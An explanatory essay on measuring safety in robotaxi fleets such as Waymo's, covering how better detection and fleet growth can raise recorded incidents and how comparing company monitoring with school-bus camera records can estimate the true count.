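A shared report could have saved lives in the TWA crash, but it is hard to measure how many lives the reporting system has saved since. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and collision warnings also improved, and no comparable country made all those other changes without collecting reports of near misses. Counting voluntary reports doesn't help either, because the number depends on how willing people are to write them.

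The system also relies on people who know that something went wrong. A robot can't report a failure it doesn't detect, and a company has a financial interest that an individual pilot doesn't. But robot fleets can be corrected faster. An airline has to retrain thousands of pilots to act on a lesson, while Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days. This speed makes a good report more valuable, but only if the update works, so somebody has to keep checking afterwards, which the recall query is meant to do.

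Better detection can make a safer fleet look more dangerous. Suppose a fleet has 100 near misses a month and its engineers notice 20 of them. They then install better monitoring and correct some faults. Now there are 60 near misses a month, and the engineers notice 48. The reported count has more than doubled, although the true number has fallen by 40%. A manager with a target for reducing reported incidents could therefore come closer to meeting it by keeping the old monitoring.

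Fleet growth can also raise the number of recorded failures, even when the failure rate is falling. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet expanded, while the crash rate per million miles was falling. Dividing by miles corrects for growth, but better detection can still raise the recorded rate.

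When recorded failures increase, engineers can compare two independent sources to estimate whether the cars are driving worse or the monitoring is catching more. Suppose a company's monitoring finds 30 cases of its cars passing stopped school buses, the bus cameras find 20, and 15 cases appear in both. The monitoring caught 15 of the cameras' 20 cases, so its 30 cases are probably about 75% of the true total, which would be 40. If the monitoring improves, it will also catch a larger share of the cameras' cases, so the estimate shouldn't rise just because the monitoring finds more. The estimate will be too low if both sources tend to miss the same cases, such as those on dark mornings.

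The calculation requires a record of who found each event. NHTSA asked Waymo how it had first learned of each school-bus incident. If NHTSA published the answers, outsiders could estimate how many incidents neither the company nor the cameras had found.
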